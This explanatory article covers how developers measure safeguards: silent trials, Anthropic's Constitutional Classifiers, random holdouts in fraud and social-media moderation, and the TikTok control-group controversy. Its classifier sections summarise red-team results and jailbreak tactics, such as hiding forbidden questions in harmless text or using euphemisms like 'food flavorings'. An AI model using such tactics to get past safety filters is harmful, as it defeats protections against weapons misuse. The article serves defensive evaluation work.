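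Silent running has a longer history in hospitals, where researchers call it a silent trial. *AI as an intervention* describes it as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital had a model predict the length of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. Clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect how long the children stayed. The hospital stored them and later compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

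A silent filter has the same advantage, because the requests it would have blocked still get answers, which the developer can read. But a chat company seldom learns what a user did with an answer, whereas a hospital learns how long each patient stayed. A silent run also doesn't show how people respond to being blocked. The new filter protects nobody during the run, so the existing safeguards have to be good enough by themselves. Anyone reading the results should check what the developer logged and for how long, because silent trials vary in method and have no settled standard even in medicine, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

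### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented tests of such a filter come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed two classifiers around Claude. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's answer as it is written and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate examples of each.

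The filter was mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need one to make a weapon, because the work has many steps and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. They illustrate this by simulating a 50-step process in which the filter sometimes halves the detail in an answer. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls about 100,000-fold. Under the same assumptions, a ten-step process becomes only about ten times less likely to succeed. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that an attacker would notice a mistake and ask again.

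The first version was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions, an exercise known as red-teaming. None of the 183 active participants found a jailbreak that worked on all ten, in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it would have been unusable as a product.

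The researchers then built a cheaper version limited to chemical weapons and ran a set of attacks with the filter on and off. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that in a test of 10,000 synthetic prompts, 86 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

The researchers kept only prompts that worked against a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing, so neither figure is the success rate of real attackers. Claude's own refusals stopped 14 percent of these attacks, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest. The figures also depend on the grading rule. A language model counted an answer as a success if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

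A second comparison used prompts that people had written while attacking the prototype. This time an answer had to contain half as much detail as an unprotected model's.

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks among sampled red-team prompts |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Claude's trained refusals | about 14% |
| Refusals and the input classifier | 2% |
| Refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

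In both tests the classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that got past Claude's refusals. This cut the attack success rate by 82 percentage points on the synthetic set but by less than 14 on the human one. The human attackers had reworded their questions to slip past the filter, often until the answers were no longer very harmful, which is why even the model with no safeguards failed to give a harmful enough answer 84 percent of the time. With no filter to avoid, they could have asked directly and would probably have succeeded far more often. The comparison on the human set therefore understates what the classifiers contributed.

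To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers ran 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's website through the system. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. But a filter of this kind can only add refusals, so if the same conversations and answers went through both versions, the classifiers did block 19 more, and the only uncertainty is how well the sample represents the rest of the traffic. A count of 19 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The paper's test treated the two refusal rates as separate measurements, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

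Chemists would also get a much worse service than the average of 0.38 suggests. On 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Claude refused 3.6 percent by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26 percent.

The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

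Other weaknesses appeared only when people attacked the complete system. During the prototype test, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. No single technique in the synthetic set had produced answers to all ten chemical questions. But when Anthropic opened the newer system to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants got it to answer all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a criminal's would be, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

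### The successor, version by version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the filter. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, or to have Claude call chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but used more compute, so they put a classifier that needs little compute in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic.

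In the final version, a probe screened traffic first. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores.

| Version | Computing, with the rebuilt 2025 design as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
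|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues don't give total hours for the other three versions, so the number of attempts is the only measure of effort that covers all four.

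The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the system, says it adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker, because the counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the rebuilt 2025 design, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage version, they would find one or none about half the time. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helped. But this comparison also assumes that attempts are independent, and one person may make thousands of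 similar ones.

The conditions also changed between versions. The filters guarded three different Claude models. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their grading rules. The samples and rules should have made attackers more effective, in which case the newer filters improved by more than the table shows. But the table leaves out the universal jailbreaks that expert attackers outside the reward programme found for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

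A successful attack may also make the model less accurate, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show by how much. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a test of difficult science questions, which Claude Opus 4 normally answered with 74 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49 percent with one jailbreak and 32 percent with the other, because the model was spending effort on disguising its answers.

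### Why 0.38 and 0.05 percent are not comparable

The final version's refusal rate comes from running it silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05 percent of that traffic. In its announcement, Anthropic compares this with 0.38 percent for the original and describes an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries.

The two numbers measure different things. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals when the classifiers were added to a model that already refused some requests, so it excludes requests Claude would have refused anyway. The 0.05 is the share of all traffic that the filter flagged, including requests Claude would have refused and any that were dangerous. The paper doesn't report checking whether the flagged requests were harmless, so we can't assume that all of them were.

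Another difference is that the original figure was for a filter against chemical weapons only, while the 2026 system covers a wider range of weapons. A 2025 version covering that wider range refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, and compared with that version, the improvement looks even larger than Anthropic says. But the 2026 researchers also rebuilt the 2025 design, and their copy refused only 0.073 percent. The final version refuses about a third less than that copy.

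Much of the gap between 0.38 and 0.073 probably comes from the thresholds the researchers set. In 2025 they allowed the filter to add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer WildChat conversations and to refuse up to 5 percent of single questions. In 2026 they limited the rebuilt design to 0.1 percent on WildChat. The traffic also differed because the two measurements were about a year apart and involved different Claude models. The earlier measurement counted conversations, while the later paper describes its rate as a share of queries. A long conversation contains many queries, so the same filter would have a lower rate per query.

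To compare the two designs fairly, a developer would set their thresholds so that both stop the same share of one attack set, replay the same recorded traffic through both, and count the harmless requests that only one blocks.

### When almost nobody is dangerous

Even when a filter refuses only 0.05 percent of conversations, nearly all of those refusals can be mistakes. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and its filter blocks 5,000, including 9 of the harmful ones. The other 4,991 refusals are mistakes.

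| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | 4,991 | 5,000 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,994,999 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

The filter catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly blocks only about 1 in 2,000 harmless ones. Yet only 1 in 556 of its blocks is correct, because the base rate of harmful conversations is so low. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful and the filter were just as accurate, about 15 percent of its blocks would be correct.

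Fewer than nine of the 5,000 blocks prevented harm, because the model would have refused some of the nine harmful requests without the filter. If three blocks kept a usable answer from someone who could not have found it elsewhere, the other 4,997 made no difference to safety.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on how much harm those three cases would have caused. If each conversation costs 1 cent to run and the filter adds 1 percent to that, the extra computing costs $1,000. If each wrongful block also costs a user $1 in time and annoyance, the total is $5,991. The filter then pays for itself if the three cases would have caused about $2,000 of harm each on average, which they might not have if the subject were petty fraud.

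With weapons, the average harm comes from a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If each of the three people had one chance in a million of carrying out an attack that cost $10 billion, the expected harm would be $10,000 per case and the filter would be worth five times what it costs. At one chance in 10 million, the expected harm would be $1,000 and the filter would cost twice what it saves. No test of the filter can distinguish these two situations, so the estimate has to come from people who study how such attacks happen.

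Developers also need more than one kind of test because harmful conversations are so rare. A random sample of 5,000 conversations from this service would have about one chance in 200 of containing a harmful one, so it could measure wrongful blocks but not the share of harm the filter catches. An attack set can measure that share but not wrongful blocks. Reviewers could read all 5,000 blocked conversations in a few weeks and find the nine harmful ones, but they would have to search nearly 10 million conversations to find the one that the filter missed.

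### What would have come of the blocked requests

A blocked request shows what the person asked, but not what would have happened if the system had answered. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject, and courts with defendants they detain. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which named the problem, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges' decisions therefore determine which outcomes are recorded, and the defendants they release are not a random sample of all defendants.

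D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a program could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. If the program would have rejected someone the officers had approved, the company could check whether that person had repaid. It couldn't do this for people the program would have approved but the officers had turned down, because they never received a loan.

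In an invented example, officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default, a rate of 10 percent. The program would approve 700, of whom the officers approved 550 and rejected 150. Of the 550, 40 defaulted. If all 150 rejected applicants would have repaid, the program's default rate is 40 out of 700, or 6 percent. If all would have defaulted, it is 190 out of 700, or 27 percent. The records therefore can't show whether the program is better or worse than the officers. D'Amour explains that the width of this range depends on how many people the officers rejected but the program would accept, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

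Filters have the same asymmetry. A company can test a stricter filter by running it silently, because requests that only the new filter would block still get answers. It can't test a looser filter this way, because the old one already blocks the requests that the looser one would let through. An operator who suspects that a filter is too strict therefore lacks the outcomes that would settle the matter.

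Comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness can narrow the range. The 2017 paper does this with judges. Some release more defendants than others, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people a strict judge would have held. Two live filters with different thresholds would provide similar evidence, but only about requests that the looser one lets through.

Another approach is to assume that rejected cases would have turned out like accepted ones with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when this gives a definite answer. The decision-maker must not have acted on anything missing from the records, and every type of case must have had some chance of acceptance. Judges and loan officers often break the first condition, for example by reacting to an applicant's manner in an interview. A text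 filter is likely to meet it, because it acts only on text that the company can store. But a filter with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, because it blocks every request above the threshold and so leaves no similar requests with known outcomes for comparison.

A developer can learn part of what would have happened without the filter by sending a blocked request to a private copy of the model with the filter off. An expert can then judge how dangerous the answer is. This doesn't reveal whether the user was a student or a poisoner, or whether they would have acted on the answer. To learn that from experience, the developer would have to let through a random sample of blocked requests and accept the risk.

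## Withholding a safeguard from users at random

An operator can let through a random sample of the requests a safeguard would block, or go further and withhold the safeguard from a random share of users. The best-documented examples of both methods come from payment companies and social media platforms.

### Why chance has to decide

Suppose a chat service lets users switch off its filter, and those who do commit twice as much fraud as those who leave it on. The filter may have been preventing fraud, or people who planned fraud may have been more likely to switch it off. Comparing the months before and after a filter's launch has a similar problem, because a new scam may have appeared in the meantime. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, describes the same difficulty on social media. A platform's algorithm learns from what people watch, so a feed full of hateful posts reflects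 both the algorithm and the user's taste.

Random assignment removes this ambiguity. Let Y(off) be the harm that would follow if a particular user had no safeguard, and Y(on) the harm if they had it. If a random number decides who goes into the holdout, the average of Y(off) in the holdout is the same as the average for all users, apart from chance, and the protected group likewise gives the average of Y(on) for all users. Therefore

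$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{holdout}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{protected}] = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{off}) - Y(\text{on})]$$

The company can measure the left side, and the right side is the average effect of withholding the safeguard.

Withholding a safeguard at random measures its effect only if the company compares the groups as it assigned them, including people who later left. In Kalra's experiment, users who had seen the most hateful posts were more likely to leave the platform after their feeds changed. Comparing only the users who stayed would have meant comparing two different kinds of people. Kalra calculated how far the departures could have distorted the results and found that the range was narrow.

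### What to randomise, how much and for how long

Randomising users makes sense when the safeguard may change how people behave over weeks, for example by teaching them to reword their requests or driving them to another service. But the same people bear the risk for the whole test. If the company instead randomises items, such as single requests or posts, it spreads the risk across many people and nobody is unprotected for long, but it learns little about the effect of being blocked repeatedly.

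Randomising items also helps attackers who retry. If a filter releases 2 percent of blocked requests at random, someone who submits the same request 35 times has about an even chance of getting it through. Payment fraud has this problem, because a thief may try a stolen card ten times in a row. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends making one random decision for the whole payment session. A chat service could make one random decision for each account, so that retrying doesn't help.

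A company can also randomise whole regions, which is useful when users affect one another. But there are far fewer regions than users, and regions differ in language, law and wealth, so random assignment is less likely to produce two similar groups.

The holdout should be no larger than needed to answer the question, but it has to last long enough for the harm to be detected. Cardholders can take weeks or months to dispute a payment, and Manapat describes leaving about 60 days for disputes to arrive before using the data. The company can limit the exposure by giving each item or user the safeguard after a fixed delay, but the experiment then measures only the harm that occurs during the delay.

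### Releasing a random share of what a filter blocks

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests in a month. The operator releases 2 percent of them at random, and 6 of those 200 prove harmful. That is 3 percent, so the operator estimates that about 300 of the 10,000 were harmful. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six events, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.4 percent, or 110 to 640 requests. The test allowed six harms that the filter would have prevented, and it gave 194 people answers they would otherwise have been refused.

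Whether the estimate is good enough depends on how much the operator values preventing a harm. If each wrongful block loses 0.2 units, as in the invented chat service at the start, blocking the 9,700 harmless requests loses 1,940 units. Ignoring running costs, the filter is worth keeping if preventing a harm is worth more than about 6.5 units. This break-even point is 18 units at one end of the interval and 2.9 at the other. An operator who values a prevented harm at 50 units can stop after one month, because the filter is worth keeping anywhere in that range. An operator who values it at 5 units still can't tell whether to keep the filter, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many releases and 24 harms.

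Online shops and payment companies routinely use this method. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel company Booking.com, describes always approving a certain percentage of transactions as common practice, but warns that this is expensive because the company knowingly lets fraud through.

Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented figures. A company processes a million payments and normally blocks any with a fraud score above 50. Of the 100,000 payments above that threshold, it releases a random 5 percent, or 5,000, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 payments above the threshold, so the company estimates that 80,000 of those were fraudulent. It also finds 10,000 frauds among the payments scoring 50 or below. The score therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89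 percent. The company could not have calculated this percentage without releasing some of the payments it would normally block.

### Unequal chances of release

Operators often want to release risky items less often than doubtful ones. They can still estimate the total if they record each item's chance of release and weight the results accordingly:

$$\hat H = \sum_{i \in \text{released}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

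Here p is an item's chance of release, and y is 1 if the item proves harmful and 0 if it doesn't. A harmful item with a 1-in-50 chance of release counts as 50 if the operator releases it and 0 otherwise, so it contributes 1 on average. The formula fails for items with no chance of release, because they add nothing to the sum however harmful they are.

At Stripe, the chance of release falls as the fraud score rises. Manapat compares this to spending a budget. A company willing to deliberately allow $10,000 of fraud a month should spend most of it near the threshold, where it is least sure of its decisions, and very little on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent.

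This saves less than it appears to when the aim is to estimate total harm. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 blocked requests have lower scores and include 100 harmful ones, while the other 2,000 have higher scores and include 200.

| | Equal chances | Lower chance for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of release, lower scores | 2% | 2.4% |
| Chance of release, higher scores | 2% | 0.4% |
| Requests released, on average | 200 | 200 |
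| Harms caused, on average | 6 | 3.2 |
| Standard error of the estimated 300 | 121 | 232 |

The unequal plan causes about half as much harm, but its estimate is nearly twice as uncertain because each harmful request from the higher group counts as 250. To match the precision of the equal-chance plan, the operator would have to release many more requests, causing about 12 harms. Unequal chances work better for choosing a threshold, which depends mostly on the requests near it, or for a filter that gives the most serious harms its highest scores.

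Stripe faced the same uncertainty. Its estimates of its filter's accuracy over the previous 90 days fluctuated because it let through perhaps one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments. Each of these had a weight of 10,000, so the estimate shifted sharply when one entered or left the 90-day window.

A model that learns only from accepted cases may go on rejecting a small group of people about whom it has no data, a problem called *algorithmic censoring*. Giving every rejected case the same chance of acceptance may take many rounds to include anyone from that group. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) therefore considers giving the lowest-rated cases the highest chance. In lending, this would mean approving people who are likely to default, so it is an expensive way to correct the model.

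The operator can use weighted data to assess rules that have never been live. Manapat gives an example with four payments whose outcomes the company saw. One scored 10 and was legitimate, and one scored 45 and was fraudulent. Both have a weight of 1, because the company would have allowed them anyway. The company released the other two at random. One was legitimate, scored a little over 50 and has a weight of 4. The other was fraudulent, scored 65 and has a weight of 5.

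| Block payments scoring above | Share of blocked payments that are fraud | Share of all fraud blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| 50 (the current rule) | 5 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| 62 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 |

Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the same calculation on millions of payments can compare any number of thresholds or new models. Unlike silent running, it can evaluate a looser filter as well as a stricter one.

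Some companies can't let through any of the activity they would normally block. In *Virtual Control Group*, Tocker (2022) of Meta writes that control groups bring bad activity into a payment system and that product or regulatory limits often rule them out. Tocker instead matches each blocked payment with allowed payments that a model rates as about equally risky, and assumes that the blocked one would have turned out like them. On a public set of card payments whose outcomes were all known, the best version's estimate of the share of fraud among blocked payments was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. In simulations where the risk model had the wrong form, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about three-quarters of the time. An operator can't tell from the matched data alone whether the risk model is wrong, so letting through even a small random sample of payments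 that would otherwise be blocked would be a valuable check.

### When harm is rare

Suppose that none of the 200 released requests had proved harmful. The operator could not conclude that the filter prevents nothing. If each blocked request has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of finding no harm in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

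$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 harmless releases, the true rate could still be 1.5 percent, which would mean 150 harmful requests among the 10,000. The operator would need about 300,000 harmless releases to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The rule also gives a minimum length for a test. In the invented chat service, a holdout of 1 percent produces one additional harm every twelve or thirteen days on average. The company would have to run the holdout for about 37 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such harm.

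Comparing two groups takes many more people, because some harm usually occurs with the safeguard too. The approximate number needed in each group is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the safeguard. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no difference, and it should detect a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time (its power). Telling a rate of 2 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million users per group, who would suffer about 47 harms without the safeguard and 24 with it. If the safeguard prevented only a tenth as much harm, lowering the rate from 1.1 to 1 in 100,000, the test would need about 165 million users per group.

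A large service can get the same statistical power with a smaller holdout by comparing it with all other users. If 99 percent of users keep the safeguard, a holdout of about 1.58 million is enough to distinguish a harm rate of 2 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000, and it causes about 16 additional harms instead of 24. Enlarging the protected group further hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the holdout.

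Most services are too small for either design. They can instead measure something more common than the harm, such as how often users see a dangerous answer. Any conclusion about harm is then only as strong as the evidence that seeing such answers leads to it.

### Switching off personalisation for two million people

In Kalra's experiment, an Indian video platform with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop, replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts. Another 6 million randomly chosen users kept their feeds as the control group. The experiment tested a safeguard that regulators have proposed, which is to switch off the algorithms that may lead people towards extreme material. To measure exposure, Kalra used automatic classification to count "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that abuse or threaten India's Muslim minority.

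Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts than the control group. They also spent 35 percent less time on the platform and viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall, so roughly half of the reduction in toxic posts came from people viewing less. A company that reported only toxic posts per user would overstate how much the random feed lowered the proportion of posts that were toxic.

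The average also combined opposite effects. Among users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment, the number they saw fell by 49 percent from a control-group average of 38 a month. Among those who had seen the fewest, it rose from 10 to 13, because their personalised feeds had been keeping such posts away. A regulator who imposed random feeds on everyone without a trial would have exposed this second group to more toxic posts.

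Users' behaviour changed less than their feeds did. Users with random feeds shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts, but were 18 percent more likely to share one when they saw it. In a survey of over 8,000 users from the experiment, the most affected users reported spending more time on other platforms. The survey found no difference in political attitudes and was large enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. TipTop's own data could not have shown where its users went, so a company that counted harm only on its own service might have thought it had prevented harm that had moved to other platforms.

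### Spillover between the groups

All these comparisons assume that one user's safeguard does not affect another user's outcome. When it does, the effect is called spillover, and it can hide a harm completely. Suppose a messaging service stops scanning the outgoing messages of 10 percent of its users, and 100 additional scams get through. If the scammers choose their victims at random, about 10 of the victims are in the holdout and 90 are in the protected group. The rate is the same in both groups, so the company would have to count scams by sender, not by victim, to detect the effect.

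An experiment on moderation can miss its effects by tracking only the people whose posts are moderated. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) sampled 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting made Twitter 1.4 percentage points more likely to remove a tweet within three weeks. The people who had posted the reported tweets became neither less active nor less hateful, but the people they had been replying to spent about 10 percent more time on Twitter, or 10 more minutes a week.

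The increase is surprisingly large for so few additional removals. Jiménez-Durán found signs that Twitter also imposed penalties outsiders could not see, such as temporarily locking accounts, so the result measures the effect of reporting a tweet rather than of removing it.

Kalra expected little spillover on TipTop. Users there rarely follow one another, so the control group's recommendations hardly depended on what users with random feeds did. Since only 1 percent of users had random feeds, people who made videos had no reason to change what they produced. Users of chat services also seldom interact, but a fraud or cyberattack may harm anyone, including people who don't use the service.

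Randomising regions keeps more of the spillover inside each group, at a price. People in the same region tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional person adds less information. The number of users needed grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of users per region and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same region. With 100,000 users per region and a correlation of only 0.0001, the factor is about 11. The test that needed 2.35 million users per group now needs about 26 million, or roughly 260 regions in each group.

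A small holdout can't show how the whole system would adapt if everyone lost the safeguard. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a post by a former social media employee, describes an internal report that defended the ranking of posts in users' feeds. The company had turned ranking off for a small group for a few weeks, and these users enjoyed the service less. But people had been producing large amounts of mediocre material for years because the ranking would sort it, and they might never have produced so much without ranking.

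For a filter against abuse, the bias probably runs the other way. If a company switches the filter off for 1 percent of accounts, most criminals will not notice and will act as if it were still on, but word will spread if the company switches it off for everyone. Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters change their attacks until one works and then repeat it more often. A small, short holdout may therefore understate the harm of full removal, though a long one may overstate it if attackers discover which accounts are unprotected and concentrate on them.

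### Meta's holdouts

Meta withholds enforcement from a small share of posts that break its rules and compares them with posts it has acted on. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated on March 9, 2026, the company still acts on every post in the holdout, after a delay of at most 28 days. An undated copy of the page gives a limit of 7 days. The 28-day limit appears to be current, so Meta may have raised it from 7 days. Meta says it never delays enforcement for severe violations, such as images of child exploitation.

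This design sensibly randomises posts instead of people, so no user loses all protection, and excludes the worst material altogether. But enforcement against that material probably prevents the most serious harm, so the holdouts can't measure Meta's most valuable safeguards.

The promise to act eventually may protect users less than it seems to. A post is likely to get most of its views in its first days, and removing an abusive post after four weeks does little for the person it was aimed at. Meta's page doesn't include the size of its holdouts or any results, so outsiders can't compare what the company learned with what users were exposed to.

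### TikTok's control group

In late 2021, TikTok developed a change to its algorithm that broke up "filter bubbles", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as loneliness or extreme dieting. By early 2022 it had given the change to 90 percent of its US users. It kept the other 10 percent, about 15 million people at the time, on the old version to measure the difference. The experiment became public on August 4, 2026, when Olivia Carville reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on a confidential company document from March 2023. The blog post *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces her report.

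One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok's system selected his account at random on January 25, 2022, and according to the document, the safeguard did not work on his account "by design". He died by suicide the following month. TikTok later reviewed 7,563 videos that it had shown him in his last two weeks. It found that 73 percent dealt with subjects such as mental health struggles or break-ups without violating its rules, and that almost 10 percent violated its rules on suicide and self-harm.

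TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes worked as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. In a written statement, it said it was deeply committed to users' safety, especially teenagers', and expressed sympathy for families who had suffered a loss.

Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* points out that the review doesn't show that the missing safeguard caused his death. Nobody knows what he would have seen or done with the safeguard on. An experiment with 15 million people in the holdout could in principle have shown whether the safeguard reduced exposure to such videos, and perhaps whether it saved lives. But TikTok has published no results, and the document describes the decision as a balance between safety and measuring the effect on the number of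 daily users.

For that purpose the holdout was far larger than it needed to be. If the time people spend on the app has a standard deviation equal to its average, comparing 15 million users with the other 135 million could detect a change of about 0.08 percent in average time. A holdout of 100,000 could detect a change of 0.9 percent. Pixel Envy's blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* contrasts TikTok's approach with that of Google, which first tries new features on a small, narrow group. The post argues that launching to 90 percent of users suggests TikTok already thought the change was promising.

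TikTok's reviewers recommended cutting the control group to less than 1 percent and limiting each user's time in it to 7 days, down from six months or a year. According to an update in the document, even a group a tenth as large would have left at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard. A former team leader in TikTok's safety department told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry, but that this one was much too large and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

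In a lawsuit partly unsealed in October 2026, New York alleges that TikTok gave some users a placebo version of Algo Refresh, a button meant to reset their recommendations, Biometric Update reports. The placebo button appeared to work but did nothing. The state counts more than 63,000 placements in placebo groups across three tests in 2023, though some people may be counted more than once. A placebo can separate the effect of the reset from the effect of believing it happened, much as a dummy instruction does in an ablation. But these users had asked for help and believed they had received it. An employee warned at the time that a placebo contradicted the purpose of giving people control. TikTok told reporters that it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice and that the allegations mischaracterise Algo Refresh, according to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok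 gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*.

### Consent, uncertainty and when to stop

Most people's first objection is the lack of consent. In WSHU's *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal said that TikTok had used 15 million people as "guinea pigs", which he called morally wrong and potentially illegal. Companies usually rely on their terms of service for consent, as Kalra's experiment did. Few people read these terms, and accepting them is weak evidence that someone would agree to go without a particular protection. Asking each user would be more honest, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused. The company could deal with this by randomising only among those who agreed, although the result would apply only to people like them. None of these procedures gets consent from third parties, such as someone a user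 defrauds.

Consent matters less when the experimenter doesn't know which group will be better off. Medical researchers call this equipoise, and it is the usual justification for giving half the patients in a trial the older treatment. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal accept that testing whether a safeguard works is common practice, but object that TikTok seemed to be testing the safeguard's effect on engagement. If a company already believes that a safeguard protects people and is unsure only about lost revenue, the users who go without it bear a risk for the company's benefit. The senators also asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand, why it had included minors, and whether it had ever dropped a safety feature because of its effect on engagement.

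The case for holdouts is that launching an untested safeguard is also an experiment on everyone, but without a control group. Companies don't ask users to consent to a new filter, and they may never find out if it does harm. Kalra's results show that a safeguard can do harm, since the people who had been seeing the fewest hateful posts saw more of them when given random feeds. A filter on questions about self-harm might likewise turn away people who were looking for help. Leaving such a filter in place for years without testing it could do more damage than withholding it from a few thousand adults for a week.

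This argument justifies testing whether a safeguard works, but not every way of testing it. TikTok could have tried its change first on a small group of adults and kept the most dangerous videos out of everyone's feeds. If a company can't give everybody a new safeguard at once, it can choose the order at random, which provides a control group without making anyone wait longer than necessary. It can also compare two safeguards, so that no one goes without. Taking away a protection that people already have is harder to defend than delaying a new one, because they may be relying on it. Accounts differ on which of these TikTok did. WSHU describes the company as removing safety features, but Businessweek reports that the control group kept the old version of the app.

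A company should also decide in advance what would end the test early. Suppose serious incidents affect 2 in 100,000 protected users a month. A holdout of 500,000 people would have about 10 incidents in a month if the safeguard made no difference. The company could commit to restoring the safeguard as soon as the count reached 18. Chance alone would trigger this rule in about 1.4 percent of such tests. If withholding the safeguard doubled the incident rate, the rule would end the test within the month about 70 percent of the time. The number should be fixed beforehand because a team that checks for a significant difference ten times as the data come in, each time at the 5 percent level, will raise a false alarm in about 19 percent of tests.

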